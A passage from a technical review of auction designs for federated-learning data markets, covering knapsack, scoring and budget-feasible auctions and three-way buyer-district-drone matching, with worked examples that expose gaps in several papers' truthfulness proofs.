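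These results show which of the three auctions is best, but not how close any of them comes to the best possible assignment, because Jiao and colleagues didn't compute it. They also drew the training and test auctions from the same distribution, so the simulations don't show how well the learned rule works when real owners differ from the simulated ones. A buyer with little experience of a market also wouldn't have thousands of realistic past auctions to train on.

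### Le and colleagues' auction

In the auction of Le and colleagues, phone users request sub-channels and antennas, so choosing among them resembles packing a bag of limited size with the most valuable items. This is called a knapsack problem, and it is also NP-hard. The auctioneer keeps only each user's highest-surplus bid and divides that surplus by a weighted sum of the sub-channels and antennas requested. It then accepts users in descending order of this ratio until one doesn't fit.

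To take a simple case, suppose a base station has ten sub-channels, antennas are plentiful, and every user's work is worth 20.

| User | Sub-channels | Bid | Surplus | Surplus per sub-channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 8 | 12 | 3 |
| Y | 5 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Z | 5 | 14 | 6 | 1.2 |

X and Y win and use nine sub-channels, leaving too few for Z. X would still have won with any surplus above 1.2 per sub-channel, or 4.8 in total, so its critical payment is 20 − 4.8 = 15.2. By the same reasoning, Y receives 20 − 6 = 14.

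Now add a user with two bids, one with a surplus of 5 for a single sub-channel and one with a surplus of 6 for six sub-channels. The auctioneer considers only the second bid and rejects it because its surplus is just 1 per sub-channel. If the user inflates the cost in that bid by 2, its surplus falls to 4 and the auctioneer considers the first bid instead. That bid has a surplus of 5 per sub-channel, fits alongside X and Y, and wins, so the user gains 3.8 by lying. In their proof that users bid honestly, Le and colleagues treat each bid as if it came from a separate bidder, overlooking that one user controls all of their own bids.

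They call the auction "primal-dual" because of how they bound its losses. The dual problem puts a price on each sub-channel and antenna. If the prices are high enough that no rejected bid would be worth accepting, then the value of all the resources at those prices, plus the winners' surplus, is an upper limit on the best possible welfare. From this they derive that the best assignment is worth at most

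$$1 + \frac{\kappa\,\Upsilon}{\Upsilon - S}$$

times the greedy one. Here $\Upsilon$ is the weighted total of the station's resources, $S$ is the largest single request, and $\kappa$ measures how much the bids of one user differ in size. If each user submits one bid and nobody asks for more than a tenth of the resources, the limit is about 2.1.

The proof seems to assume that the auction stops only when nearly all the resources are in use, but with two resources, one can run out while the other is mostly unused. One of the simulated settings has 100 sub-channels with a weight of 0.5 and 100 antennas with a weight of 1. Suppose ten users each want ten sub-channels and almost no antennas, for a surplus of 5.05 each, and ten others each want ten of both, for a surplus of 15 each. The first ten rank slightly higher, take all the sub-channels, and produce a welfare of 50.5. The other ten would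 have produced 150, about three times as much.

In simulations with 10 to 50 users, the greedy auction's welfare was below the exact optimum but well above the theoretical minimum. The main result is that its welfare was 400% higher than that of a fixed-price scheme, but that scheme is a weak baseline. It serves users in order of arrival, at a set price for each sub-channel and antenna, until the resources run out. Its default price was also the lowest of those tried, and its welfare rose at first when Le and colleagues raised the price. The auction had higher welfare at every price tried, but a comparison with the best fixed price would be more informative than the 400% figure.

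### Scoring auctions and paying the bid

Some buyers may prefer a simpler auction in which winners receive exactly what they asked for. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *FMore*, designed one for edge computing, where small servers, laptops and sensors train close to where the data originates. At the start of each training round, the buyer publishes a scoring rule:

$$S(q, p) = s(q) - p$$

A seller's score is $s(q) - p$, where $q$ lists the qualities on offer, such as data size, computing power and bandwidth, $s(q)$ converts them into points, and $p$ is the price the seller asks. Sellers submit their qualities and prices in sealed bids, and the $K$ sellers with the highest scores win. If three sellers offer qualities worth 8, 10 and 12 points at prices of 3, 6 and 9, their scores are 5, 4 and 3. If $K = 2$, the first two sellers win and receive their asking prices of 3 and 6.

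The buyer shows sellers what it wants through the form of $s(q)$. A weighted sum suits resources that can replace one another, while a minimum suits resources that are useful only together, because extra bandwidth then does not raise $s(q)$ unless computing power rises too. Bidding takes each seller little computation, and the auction adds one exchange of short messages per round.

Sellers who receive their own bids ask for more than their costs. To predict how much more, Zeng and colleagues use earlier work by the economist Yeon-Koo Che. In Che's model, each seller has a private cost parameter $\theta$, and knows the distribution $F$ from which everyone's parameters come. The seller first picks the quality that maximises $s(q) - c(q,\theta)$, the points it earns minus its cost, without regard to the competition. It then adds a margin to its cost. With $N$ sellers, one winner and a highest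 possible parameter of $\bar\theta$, the price is

$$p(\theta) = c(q,\theta) + \int_{\theta}^{\bar\theta} c_\theta(q(t),t)\left(\frac{1-F(t)}{1-F(\theta)}\right)^{N-1} dt,$$

where $c_\theta$ is the rate at which cost rises with the parameter. If all sellers offer the same quality and their costs are spread evenly up to 12, the margin is simply the distance to 12 divided by $N$. A seller with a cost of 6 bids 9 against one rival and 7 against five. More sellers mean lower prices for the buyer, and more winning places mean higher margins for the sellers.

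The published formula for several winners seems to miscalculate a seller's chance of winning. It adds up the chances of having no rival ahead, one rival ahead, and so on, but doesn't count the different rivals who could be the one ahead. If three sellers with costs spread evenly between 0 and 12 compete for two places, the formula gives a bid of 9 for a seller with a cost of 6, while the correct bid is 9.33. The difference is small here, but the simulated sellers used this formula to calculate their bids.

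Zeng and colleagues call the auction incentive compatible, meaning only that sellers don't gain by misstating their qualities. Their proof covers sellers who understate their qualities. They handle overstatement by assuming that sellers deliver what they promise and by blacklisting those who don't.

In simulations with 100 sellers and 20 winners per round, using three image datasets and one of news headlines, the auction needed 51.3% fewer rounds on average than random selection to reach a given accuracy, and the trained model's accuracy was 28% better. On a real cluster with 31 edge nodes and an aggregator, accuracy was 44.9% better and training took 38.4% less time. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the auction reached 50% accuracy after 8 rounds and 428 seconds, while random selection took almost 17 rounds and 1,553 seconds.

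The auction's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 59.9% after 20 rounds, so for that to be a 44.9% improvement, random selection must have been at about 41%. But random selection's accuracy was fluctuating and had already reached 50% around round 17, so measuring a few rounds earlier would have shown a much smaller gap.

These 2020 results are also stronger evidence for choosing good data than for using auctions. The simulated scoring rule favors sellers who have more data and cover more classes, while random selection ignores both. A buyer who picked the largest and most varied datasets and paid every seller a flat fee might have done as well, but the experiments don't test this.

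If the buyer always chooses the top-scoring sellers, the same few keep winning, and when each seller has little data, the model learns their examples too closely. Zeng and colleagues suggest going down the ranking and accepting each seller with some probability until all the places are full. A low probability brings in more varied data but slows training. In one test, the model reached only 85% accuracy with a probability of 0.3, a level it reached by round 11 with a probability of 0.9.

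### Buying on a fixed budget

So far the buyer has paid whatever the rule sets. Many buyers have a fixed budget, and critical payments can exceed it even when the winning bids don't. In the first example, the winning bids add up to 8 and the payments to 12, so a buyer with 10 could cover the bids but not the payments.

Singer gives an example of how far VCG can exceed the buyer's budget. Suppose all sellers are equally valuable, all but one have tiny costs, and the last one's cost equals the whole budget. VCG hires all the cheap sellers. Each of them could have asked for almost the entire budget and still won, so VCG pays each of them the entire budget. With 100 cheap sellers, the buyer would spend 100 times its budget.

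Cutting the payments down afterwards would destroy the incentive to bid honestly. The selection rule itself has to change so that its critical payments fit the budget. For sellers who are equally valuable to the buyer, Singer's rule is short. Sort the bids from lowest to highest, $c_1 \le c_2 \le \dots$, and find the largest number $k$ for which

$$c_k \le \frac{B}{k},$$

where $B$ is the budget. Hire the $k$ lowest bidders and pay each of them $B/k$ or the next bid $c_{k+1}$, whichever is lower.

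Suppose the budget is 12 and the bids are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 9. Splitting the budget equally among three sellers gives each 4, which covers the third-lowest bid of 4. Splitting it among four gives each 3, which is less than the fourth-lowest bid of 5. The buyer therefore hires the three lowest bidders and pays each of them 4, which uses up the budget.

The comparison with the next bid is necessary. If the bids were 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.8, the equal share would still be 4, but a winner who bid above 3.8 would lose its place to the fourth seller, so the critical payment is 3.8. If the buyer paid 4 anyway, the fourth seller could bid 3.4, below its cost of 3.8, and win with a profit of 0.2.

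This rule always hires at least half as many sellers as a buyer who knew everyone's cost could afford. No deterministic truthful rule can guarantee more than half. Suppose the budget is 12 and two sellers both have a cost of 7. The buyer can afford only one, and a rule that guarantees any fraction of the best possible number must hire one. If the winner's cost were 1 instead, it would still win because selection is monotone, and its critical payment would be at least 7. That would leave at most 5, too little to hire the other seller. A buyer who knew the costs could hire both for 8.

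When some datasets are more valuable than others, sellers can share the budget in proportion to their data's value. The auctioneer ranks sellers by value per unit of cost and accepts them in order until a bid exceeds that seller's share, calculated among the seller and those ranked above it. With a budget of 12, values of 6, 4 and 2, and a bid of 3 from each seller, the first two win, with shares of 12 × 6/10 = 7.2 and 12 × 4/10 = 4.8. The third loses because its share would be only 12 × 2/12 = 2. *On the Approximability of Budget Feasible Mechanisms* (2010) proves that with unequal values no deterministic rule can guarantee more than 1/(1 + √2), or about 41%, of the value a fully informed buyer would get.

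Overlapping datasets, which are usual in federated learning, cause more trouble. A seller's extra value then depends on which sellers rank before it, and the ranking depends on its bid, so a payment based on that value would reward dishonest bids. Singer's solution chooses at random between giving the whole budget to the most valuable seller and running a modified sharing rule as if the budget were only about 6% of its real size. The rule uses a reduced budget because critical payments can be many times the shares. On average, the buyer gets at least 1/118 of the value that a fully informed buyer would. Later work has reduced this factor of 118 to 4.45 for deterministic auctions, according to *A Competitive Posted-Price Mechanism for Online Budget-Feasible Auctions* (2025), and *Compensation Design* (2026) gives the current best as 3.798. These are worst cases, and a typical auction should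 do better.

The survey by Tang and colleagues describes several federated-learning auctions that choose winners within a given budget. One of them, FAIR, uses a greedy rule based on Myerson's theorem and takes data quality into account when it merges the models. Such auctions maximise the value the buyer gets within its budget, not the surplus, which is value minus cost. A buyer with enough budget left will therefore hire an owner whose data adds 2 in value but costs 5.

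*Budget-Feasible Mechanisms for Submodular Welfare Maximization in Procurement Auctions* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the first rule with a proven guarantee for surplus under a budget when returns diminish. In this descending auction, the auctioneer first offers every seller the full budget, then lowers the offers step by step, and sellers leave when the price no longer suits them. The rule also keeps the buyer from paying more than the data is worth. The guarantee is weak, however. If the best set is worth $V$ and costs $C$, the auction achieves a surplus of at least about $0.088V - C$, which is positive only when the set costs less than about 9% of its value.

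*From Welfare to Utility* (2026) shows that when a buyer cares about its own gain (value minus payments), no rule can guarantee it any fixed share of the best possible gain unless it knows something beforehand about the distribution of sellers' costs.

A budgeted auction can't help a buyer who depends on one particular seller. In Singer's example, a corkscrew is for sale alongside many bottles of wine, which are worthless without it. A rule with any guarantee has to buy the corkscrew at any price up to the full budget, so the corkscrew's critical payment is the full budget and nothing is left for wine. A buyer who can't train a useful model without one hospital's scans would face the same problem, and would probably do better to negotiate with that hospital directly.

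## How are several buyers matched to data owners?

When several buyers want data at once, the auctioneer must also decide which buyer each data owner works for, and the best trade for one buyer can block good trades for the others. Suppose buyers X and Y each want one data owner, and owners A and B are available. The table shows the surplus of each possible trade.

| | Owner A | Owner B |
|---|---|---|
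| Buyer X | 10 | 8 |
| Buyer Y | 9 | not feasible |

Y can't use B because B has fewer records than Y's minimum. X's best trade is with A, but then Y gets nobody and the total is 10. If X takes B instead, that trade is worth only 8, but Y can have A in a trade worth 9, so the total is 17.

### The market as a 0-1 programme

Cheng and colleagues add drones to this problem, so the auctioneer chooses among trades with three parties: a buyer $l$, a district $m$ and a drone $n$. The variable $x_{l,m,n}$ is 1 if that trade takes place and 0 if it doesn't, which is why mathematicians call this a 0-1 programme. The auctioneer looks for the values of $x$ that give the highest total surplus:

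$$\max_{x}\ \sum_{l}\sum_{m}\sum_{n} x_{l,m,n}\,\bigl(v_{l,m,n} - q_{m,l} - s_{n,m,l}\bigr)$$

Here $v_{l,m,n}$ is the buyer's value for the trade, $q_{m,l}$ the district's sell-bid and $s_{n,m,l}$ the drone operator's. Cheng and colleagues call this total the buyers' revenue, but it is the welfare if the sellers bid their costs. Four constraints limit the choice:

- Each buyer takes part in at most one trade: $\sum_{m,n} x_{l,m,n} \le 1$ for every $l$.
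- Each district takes part in at most one trade: $\sum_{l,n} x_{l,m,n} \le 1$ for every $m$.
- Each drone takes part in at most one trade: $\sum_{l,m} x_{l,m,n} \le 1$ for every $n$.
- The district's dataset for the buyer is at least as large as the buyer's minimum, or else $x_{l,m,n} = 0$.

In the paper, the sums in the first two constraints leave out the drones. Taken literally, this would let a district serve several buyers as long as each brought a different drone, but the paper's text rules that out.

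The auctioneer can't calculate any surplus without the buyers' values. Cheng and colleagues say that a buyer submits only its minimum data size, but both of their algorithms take the values as input, so the buyers have to reveal those too.

### Seller pairs and joint bids

Two kinds of seller with separate price lists don't fit an ordinary reverse auction, so Cheng and colleagues treat a district and a drone as one seller, called a seller pair, whose joint bid is the sum of the two sell-bids. In the earlier example, District A asked buyer 1 for 2.4 and the drone operator asked for 2.2, so their joint bid is 4.6. If buyer 1 values the photos at 28.3, the surplus is 23.7.

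With ten buyers, ten districts and ten drones, there are 100 seller pairs and 1,000 possible trades, each with a single surplus. Having a single surplus for each trade makes offers easier to compare, but choosing among them is still hard because the pairs overlap. Each district belongs to ten pairs, and once one of them wins, the other nine are unavailable. If each drone worked permanently for one district, the pairs wouldn't overlap, and the auctioneer would only have to match buyers to pairs.

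### Why a third party makes matching hard

Matching two sides is easy for a computer. The Hungarian method finds the best assignment of $n$ tasks to $n$ machines in a number of steps that grows with $n^3$ (Mehbali, 2025, *Solution Approaches to the Three-Index Assignment Problem*), so doubling the market multiplies the work by about eight.

The running example shows why this is possible. If X is trading with A when Y arrives, Y takes A and X moves to B, for a change of 9 − 10 + 8 = +7. Each newcomer displaces at most one buyer, who displaces at most one other, and so on. An improvement is therefore always a single chain (or loop) of moves, and a computer can find the best one quickly.

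With drones, a buyer who takes a new district and a new drone may displace two other buyers, one from each. Each of those buyers then needs a new district and a new drone, so together they may displace four more. The chain of displacements becomes a branching tree, and the problem becomes NP-hard. *Greedy Matching* (2015) notes that three-way matching is one of the 21 problems Richard Karp proved NP-complete.

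Some three-party markets can still be solved efficiently. In Cheng and colleagues' simulations, the surplus of a trade is the buyer's value for the district's data minus the district's bid, the cost of flying the drone to the district, and the cost of the drone's service to the buyer. If flying were free, the auctioneer could treat the market as a network in which each buyer is a junction between districts and drones, and find the best flow through it in polynomial time. This method fails with a flying cost, which depends on both the drone and the district. Special structure in the costs probably doesn't help much then. Mehbali reports that three-way assignment stays NP-hard even in special cases where the costs come from distances that obey the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route.

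### Greedy matching

Cheng and colleagues propose a greedy assignment as a faster alternative to the exact solution. Each accepted trade rules out all others that involve the same buyer, district or drone, and the auctioneer never accepts a trade with a negative surplus.

They call this "one-sided matching" because the auctioneer and the buyers rank the seller pairs, while the sellers do not choose which buyers they serve. Most of the computation is sorting the trades by surplus, which takes a fraction of a second even for thousands of trades.

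In the running example, the greedy rule accepts the trade between X and A, which is worth 10, and then can't add another. Its total is 59% of the best possible 17. It can't do much worse than this, because the trade between X and A blocks at most two trades in the best assignment, one involving X and one involving A. The greedy rule would have accepted either of these first if it were worth more than 10, so the best assignment is worth at most 20.

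The same argument applies to every trade that the greedy rule accepts, so with two sides the rule achieves at least half of the optimal total. With three sides, each accepted trade can block three others, and the guarantee drops to a third. *Approximation algorithm for the Multicovering Problem* (2020) gives the proof for the simpler case in which all trades have equal value. In that case the greedy rule can accept trades in any order, but when their values differ, it has to start with the most valuable.

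The greedy rule can come close to its worst case. Suppose it accepts a trade between buyer X, district A and drone 1 with a surplus of 10. That trade rules out three others: X with district B and drone 2, Y with district A and drone 3, and Z with district C and drone 1. If each of those three has a surplus of 9 and no other trade is feasible, the auctioneer gets 10 instead of 27.

Picking trades in a different order wouldn't improve the guarantee. *Greedy Matching* proves that, for matching with $k \geq 3$ sides, no greedy algorithm in a broad class can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the optimum. Slower algorithms that keep revising their choices do better. When all trades count equally, one of them gets close to three quarters of the optimum for three sides.

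### The simulation results

Cheng and colleagues compared their two methods with four others. The table shows how far each method's welfare fell short of the optimum in a market with 6 buyers, 8 drones and 10 districts, and how long each took to run in a smaller market with 4 buyers, 6 drones and 8 districts.

| Method | Welfare lost | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | 0 | 151,866 |
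| Genetic algorithm (combines and varies good assignments) | 1.5% | 17,870 |
| Greedy by surplus | 2.25% | 1.09 |
| Highest value first | 25.64% | 0.36 |
| Random choice | 47.30% | 0.35 |
| Lowest joint bid first | 49.70% | 0.38 |

The greedy rule lost only slightly more welfare than the genetic algorithm and ran about 16,000 times faster. Choosing the cheapest sellers did no better than choosing at random, probably because a district's cost is proportional to its data size, so the cheapest districts tend to have the least data. Choosing the highest value also did poorly. Value depends only on the data in these simulations, so this rule doesn't account for differences in cost between drones.

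The 2.25% loss is much smaller than the 41% in the running example, partly because the simulated market has more districts and drones than buyers. A buyer who loses its first choice can usually find another that is almost as good. Every district is also large enough for every buyer, so no buyer has only one possible data owner, as Y does. Greedy matching would probably do worse in a market for scarce data, such as scans of a rare disease that only a few hospitals hold, but Cheng and colleagues didn't simulate one.

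### How large a market can an exact solver handle?

Finding the exact solution took almost two days in the table above, and nearly 26 days with 9 buyers, 5 drones and 5 districts. Cheng and colleagues conclude that it is impractical, but the long times are due more to their program than to the problem. They describe the program as relying on large numbers of enumerations and permutations. With one buyer, 5 drones and 5 districts, it took 10,097 seconds, or nearly three hours, although there are only 25 possible trades and the best is the one with the highest surplus. The market that took 26 days has about 1.8 million assignments that use every district and drone, and a program that checked a thousand per second would finish in half an hour.

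The reported times are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Cheng and colleagues average their results over 1,000 simulated auctions unless they state otherwise, and at 26 days per auction that would take 70 years. If the times are totals for 1,000 auctions, the program still needed ten seconds to compare 25 trades. The paper gives no running time for the market with 6 buyers, 8 drones and 10 districts, which produced the 2.25% figure, so it isn't clear how the program found the optimum there.

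Integer-programming solvers avoid most of this enumeration. They first allow fractional trades, which makes the problem easy, and then add constraints that rule out the fractions. Suppose only three trades are possible, each worth 10: buyer 1 with district C and drone F, buyer 1 with district D and drone E, and buyer 2 with district C and drone E. Any two of them share a party, so only one can take place. But accepting half of each trade would satisfy all the constraints, since buyer 1, district C and drone E would each be in two half-trades, and the total would be 15. The solver then adds a constraint that at most one of the three trades can take place, which lowers the total to 10. *Fast separation for the three-index assignment problem* (Dokka, Mourtos and Spieksma) gives quick ways to find such constraints. If fractions remain, the solver fixes some trades as accepted or rejected and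 solves each case separately. It drops a case once the upper limit on its value falls below the value of the best assignment found so far.

In 1991, Balas and Saltzman used this approach in *An Algorithm for the Three-Index Assignment Problem* to solve problems with up to 26 members on each side, or 17,576 possible trades. The market behind the 2.25% figure has 480 possible trades. The largest market in Cheng and colleagues' welfare comparison, with 14 buyers, 16 drones and 18 districts, has 4,032, less than a quarter of the number Balas and Saltzman handled on the computers of the time.

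Mehbali writes that only small instances of the problem can be solved exactly in a reasonable time. Researchers test approximate methods on larger ones. The test problems in *Exploitation Strategies in Conditional Markov Chain Search* (2024) have 40, 70 and 100 members on each side, and the largest have a million possible trades. An auctioneer with a couple of dozen buyers, districts and drones should therefore try an exact solver first. The solver also has to be fast enough to run many times, because VCG payments require solving the problem again for each winning pair, with that pair left out.

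### More than one owner per buyer

In Cheng and colleagues' market, a buyer can hire only one data owner. Each owner is a district, a group of phones and vehicles that train together, so one hire still gives the buyer training from several devices. But a buyer can't combine two districts that are each too small, or hire a second one to improve its model.

Cheng and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the auction could also serve buyers who want several owners if the auctioneer treats each owner as several copies, one for each buyer's demand, but they leave the details to future work. Copying owners would instead let one owner work for several buyers. For a buyer to hire several owners, the auctioneer would have to copy the buyer.

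Copying buyers also has a problem, because the programme adds up the values of separate trades, while datasets have diminishing returns. With the value function described earlier, a district with 5,000 records is worth 24.0 to a buyer. If the buyer had two copies that each hired such a district, the programme would count 48.0, but the combined 10,000 records are worth only 30.4. The second district therefore adds 6.4, which might be less than its joint bid. The programme would also apply the minimum data size to each district separately. If a buyer needed 5,000 records, it would reject two districts with 3,000 each, although together they have enough. To avoid these errors, the auctioneer would have to value whole sets of districts, as a single buyer does when it hires several data owners.

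Whether one owner could serve several buyers depends on the owner's limits. A phone may be able to train only one model at a time, while a hospital could train several and sell the results to different buyers. *Performance-Based Pricing for Federated Learning via Auction* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) studies a forward auction, in which many buyers compete to pay more to one data-rich seller. Each buyer first trains a model with the seller, and the auction then decides which buyers may use their models. Buyers bid an amount per unit of improvement, so a buyer who bids 2 per percentage point for a model that improves by 5 points offers 10. The seller can accept any number of winners, or only a fixed number if, for instance, each model sold uses up part of a limit on privacy loss.

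### Several buyers with budgets

*CARE* (Liu, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lets each buyer hire many data owners within a budget, while each owner still works for only one buyer. The owners belong to groups, and a buyer can hire only a limited number from each. For example, the members of a group may share a radio channel that gets congested, or have such similar data that hiring several of them adds little. The auctioneer maximises the total reputation of the hired owners, where reputation is a score for the quality of their past work.

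Like the drone problem, this one involves three sets, here buyers, owners and groups, but it isn't NP-hard. Each owner's group is fixed, whereas the auctioneer has to choose a drone for each district. An owner also has the same reputation whichever buyer hires them. The auctioneer can represent the problem as a network in which each owner connects to the buyers through group slots with limited capacity, then use a standard network-flow algorithm to find the best assignment.

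The first version of the auction assumes that the buyers pool their budgets, as a group of hospitals with common funding might. It extends Singer's budget rule by replacing the number of sellers with the best total reputation $\mathcal{M}$ that the group limits allow. The auctioneer sorts owners by their bid per unit of reputation, $b_i/v_i$, and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$\frac{b_k}{v_k}\,\mathcal{M}(\text{first } k \text{ owners}) \le B,$$

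where $B$ is the total budget. Suppose two buyers have 12 between them, and four owners with a reputation of 1 each bid 2, 3, 4 and 5. Without groups, Singer's rule would hire the three lowest bidders at 4 each. Now suppose those three share a channel, and each buyer can take only one owner per channel. At most two of them can work, so a price of 4 would cost 8, which is within the budget. With the fourth owner, who uses another channel, three could work, but at a price of 5 that would cost 15. The auctioneer therefore hires two of the first three and pays them 5 each, the bid of the next owner. Reputation decides which of the affordable owners win, so the cheapest one might not.

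Buyers can hire more data owners by pooling their budgets than by spending them separately. Suppose two buyers each have a budget of 7, four equally reputable owners bid 2, 3, 4 and 4.5, and there are no group limits. With a pooled budget of 14, the auctioneer hires three owners at 4.5 each.

When buyers have separate budgets, Liu and colleagues consider only prices at which some buyer could spend its whole budget on a whole number of owners. They choose the lowest such price at which there are enough owners to fill every place the buyers can afford. The prices to consider here are 7, 3.5, 2.33 and 1.75. At 3.5, the buyers could afford four owners, but only two owners have bid 3.5 or less. At 7, each buyer can afford one owner, so the auctioneer hires the two lowest bidders. It pays each of them 4, the bid at which they would lose their place. Each buyer has 3 left, which is too little to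 hire anyone else.

This method works for owners with equal reputations. When reputations differ, the auctioneer sorts the owners into classes of similar reputation, runs the method on each class, and uses the result of one class chosen at random. In the experiments, one owner could have almost ten times the reputation of another in the same class. The random choice could also leave the best class unused. The guarantee is therefore weak. With two buyers and a single class, the method achieves at least 1/50 of the best possible reputation on average.

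The results were much better than that. Liu and colleagues simulated 120 owners with 2,000 images each, some of them wrongly labelled, and between 2 and 12 buyers with budgets of 40 to 80. They compared their auctions with one designed for a single buyer, which they adapted by pooling the budgets and assigning the winners to buyers at random. The table shows the buyers' average accuracy with pooled budgets and in the new auction with separate budgets.

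| Dataset and number of buyers | New auction, pooled | New auction, separate | Adapted single-buyer auction, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing images, 2 buyers | 79.7% | 77.5% | 79.6% |
| Clothing images, 12 buyers | 78.9% | 78.1% | 56.0% |
| Colour photographs, 2 buyers | 54.6% | 53.7% | 42.2% |
| Colour photographs, 12 buyers | 52.3% | 51.4% | 31.6% |

The new auction had no real advantage with two buyers on the easier clothing images, but it clearly did with twelve buyers. This supports matching owners to buyers deliberately, although random assignment is a weak baseline. Pooling budgets changed results by only one or two percentage points, so buyers who don't trust each other enough to share money may lose little by keeping their budgets separate.

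Liu and colleagues don't account for differences in what buyers want. An owner's reputation is the same for every buyer, so in the running example the auctioneer couldn't know that A is worth more to X than to Y. Liu and colleagues suggest running a separate auction for each type of data, which would work only if each owner had just one type. The districts in Cheng and colleagues' paper have several types, and the auctioneer has to decide which to use.

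### Buyers who share a model

The assignments so far give each owner to at most one buyer. If X and Y wanted the same model, A could train it once for both. The surpluses of 10 and 9 are each net of the cost of one training job, and sharing would require only one job in total, so it would be worth at least 19. That is more than the 17 from the best assignment, and it leaves B free for other work.

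Buyers rarely want exactly the same model, but their tasks may overlap. In *FedCDC*, Shi, Ohl and Faltings (2025) propose a market in which such buyers form alliances. For example, a buyer who wants to recognise insects and another who wants to recognise flying animals both need pictures of flying insects. The platform suggests alliances based on overlaps in the classes that buyers want to recognise and the owners they have recently bid for. Buyers can accept or refuse each alliance and can rule out combinations. From the accepted alliances, the platform chooses the compatible set with the highest total score. An alliance's score is the number of buyers times the number of shared classes times the number of owners of interest.

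Each alliance then acts as an extra buyer. It hires owners and trains a model for the shared classes, while each member trains another model for the rest of its task. The member combines the two by training a third model to reproduce their average prediction on unlabelled public images, giving more weight to the more confident model. This works even if the members use different kinds of model, which they couldn't merge by averaging parameters.

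Shi and colleagues simulated three buyers and 24 owners. Each buyer wanted to recognise four kinds of image (40 for the largest dataset), and all three shared half of these. Six owners had data for the shared kinds, and another six for each buyer had data that only that buyer wanted. The table shows the buyers' average accuracy after 50 rounds with ordinary weighted averaging. In the first column, each buyer could use all twelve relevant owners. In the second, the buyers had to divide the six shared owners among them, and in the third, they formed an alliance after ten rounds.

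| Dataset | No competition | Competition | Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing images | 82.9% | 50.7% | 79.9% |
| Colour photographs, 10 classes | 66.9% | 45.8% | 68.5% |
| Colour photographs, 100 classes | 46.0% | 28.6% | 38.3% |

Competition greatly reduced the accuracy of the buyers' models. Each buyer had six owners for its own classes but only two for the shared ones, so its model leaned towards the classes with more data. An accuracy of about 50% on the clothing images is what a model would score if it always recognised its buyer's own classes and never the shared ones. The alliance recovered most of the loss on the first dataset and all of it on the second, but only a little over half on the third. Buyers might have avoided part of the loss without an alliance. Each buyer merged all its owners' models in proportion to their data, and giving more weight to the two owners with shared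 classes might have reduced the bias. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that better selection of owners could help.

The experiment involves no money, and Shi and colleagues leave open how an alliance should divide its costs. They suggest equal shares, or simpler models for members who contribute less. Equal shares might keep out a buyer who needs the shared classes only a little. The owners could also lose, because buyers bid for owners in this market, and the members of an alliance stop bidding against each other for the six shared owners. If that lowers the owners' pay below their costs, some may leave, and the alliance would have less data to share.

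## Do the payment rules make sellers bid honestly?

An auctioneer can find the best assignment only if the bids reflect the sellers' real costs. Cheng and colleagues propose two payment rules, one for the exact solution and one for the greedy assignment, and claim to prove that both lead every data owner and drone operator to bid their real costs. The proofs have gaps, and simple examples show that sellers can gain by lying under either rule.

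### Two ways to pay a seller pair

With the exact solution, the auctioneer pays each winning seller pair by VCG. The pair receives its joint bid $J$ plus the amount by which the total surplus $F$ would fall if both members stayed away. The auctioneer then splits the payment $P$ in proportion to the owner's bid $q$ and the drone operator's bid $s$:

$$P = J + (F - F_{-\text{pair}}), \qquad p_{\text{owner}} = \frac{q}{J}\,P, \qquad p_{\text{drone}} = \frac{s}{J}\,P$$

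Suppose one buyer values a job at 20 in any district. Two owners have costs of 6 and 9, and two drone operators have costs of 4 and 5, wherever they fly. The cheapest pair bids 6 + 4 = 10, leaving a surplus of 10. Without these two sellers, the other pair would do the job for 14, leaving a surplus of 6. The winning pair therefore receives 10 + (10 − 6) = 14. The owner gets six tenths of this, or 8.40, and earns 2.40. The drone operator gets 5.60 and earns 1.60.

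With the greedy assignment, the auctioneer ranks all the seller pairs for each buyer by surplus. If the buyer's value for the winning pair is $v$ and the next pair in that buyer's list has a surplus of $\tilde R$, the winning pair receives

$$P = v - \tilde R,$$

which is the joint bid at which it would have dropped level with the next pair. In the example, the next pair is the owner at 6 with the drone at 5. Its surplus is 9, so the winners receive 11 and split it in the same way. Cheng and colleagues add an empty pair with a surplus of 0 to the end of each list, so a winning pair with nobody below it receives the buyer's full value.

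### The gaps in the proofs

The proof for the first rule starts by applying the usual VCG argument to the pair as a whole, which shows that the pair does best with an honest joint bid.

Cheng and colleagues then turn to the individual sellers, but examine only the case where both lie and their lies cancel out. If the owner and the drone operator each bid 5, the joint bid is still 10 and the pair still receives 14. Each now gets 7, which leaves the owner a profit of 1 and the drone operator a profit of 3. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the drone operator gains, but argue that the owner wouldn't accept a lower profit without collusion, which they rule out.

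They don't consider an owner who raises its bid while the drone operator stays honest. The pair gains nothing overall, but the owner can still gain at the drone operator's expense.

### Overbidding for a larger share

The table shows what happens in the example when only the cheaper owner changes its bid.

| Owner's bid | Joint bid | Pair's payment | Owner's profit | Drone operator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
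| 5 | 9 | 14 | 1.78 | 2.22 |
| 6 (honest) | 10 | 14 | 2.40 | 1.60 |
| 7 | 11 | 14 | 2.91 | 1.09 |
| 8 | 12 | 14 | 3.33 | 0.67 |

The pair's payment stays at 14 because it depends only on the competing bids, but the owner's share grows with its own bid. The owner therefore gains by raising its bid toward 9, the other owner's bid, and the drone operator gains by raising its bid toward 5. If both know the competing bids, they bid just under these limits. If they don't, they have to guess. If the owner guesses too high and bids 10, it loses the job to the owner whose cost is 9, and welfare falls from 10 to 7.

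Cheng and colleagues' own simulation shows the same effect under the second rule. In a market with 8 buyers, 10 drones and 12 districts, district 1 won a job together with drone 8. The district's cost was 3.8899 and the joint bid was 5.5217. The pair received 5.5673, and the district made a profit of 0.032. If the district had bid 0.04 more, the joint bid would still have been below the payment, and the district's profit would have risen to 0.044 as long as the ranking of the other pairs stayed the same.

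The paper plots bids by this district from about 1.89 to 5.89 and reports that only the honest bid is profitable. But the profitable overbids are within 0.0456 of the district's cost, so the plotted bids were probably too far apart to show them.

### Paying each seller separately

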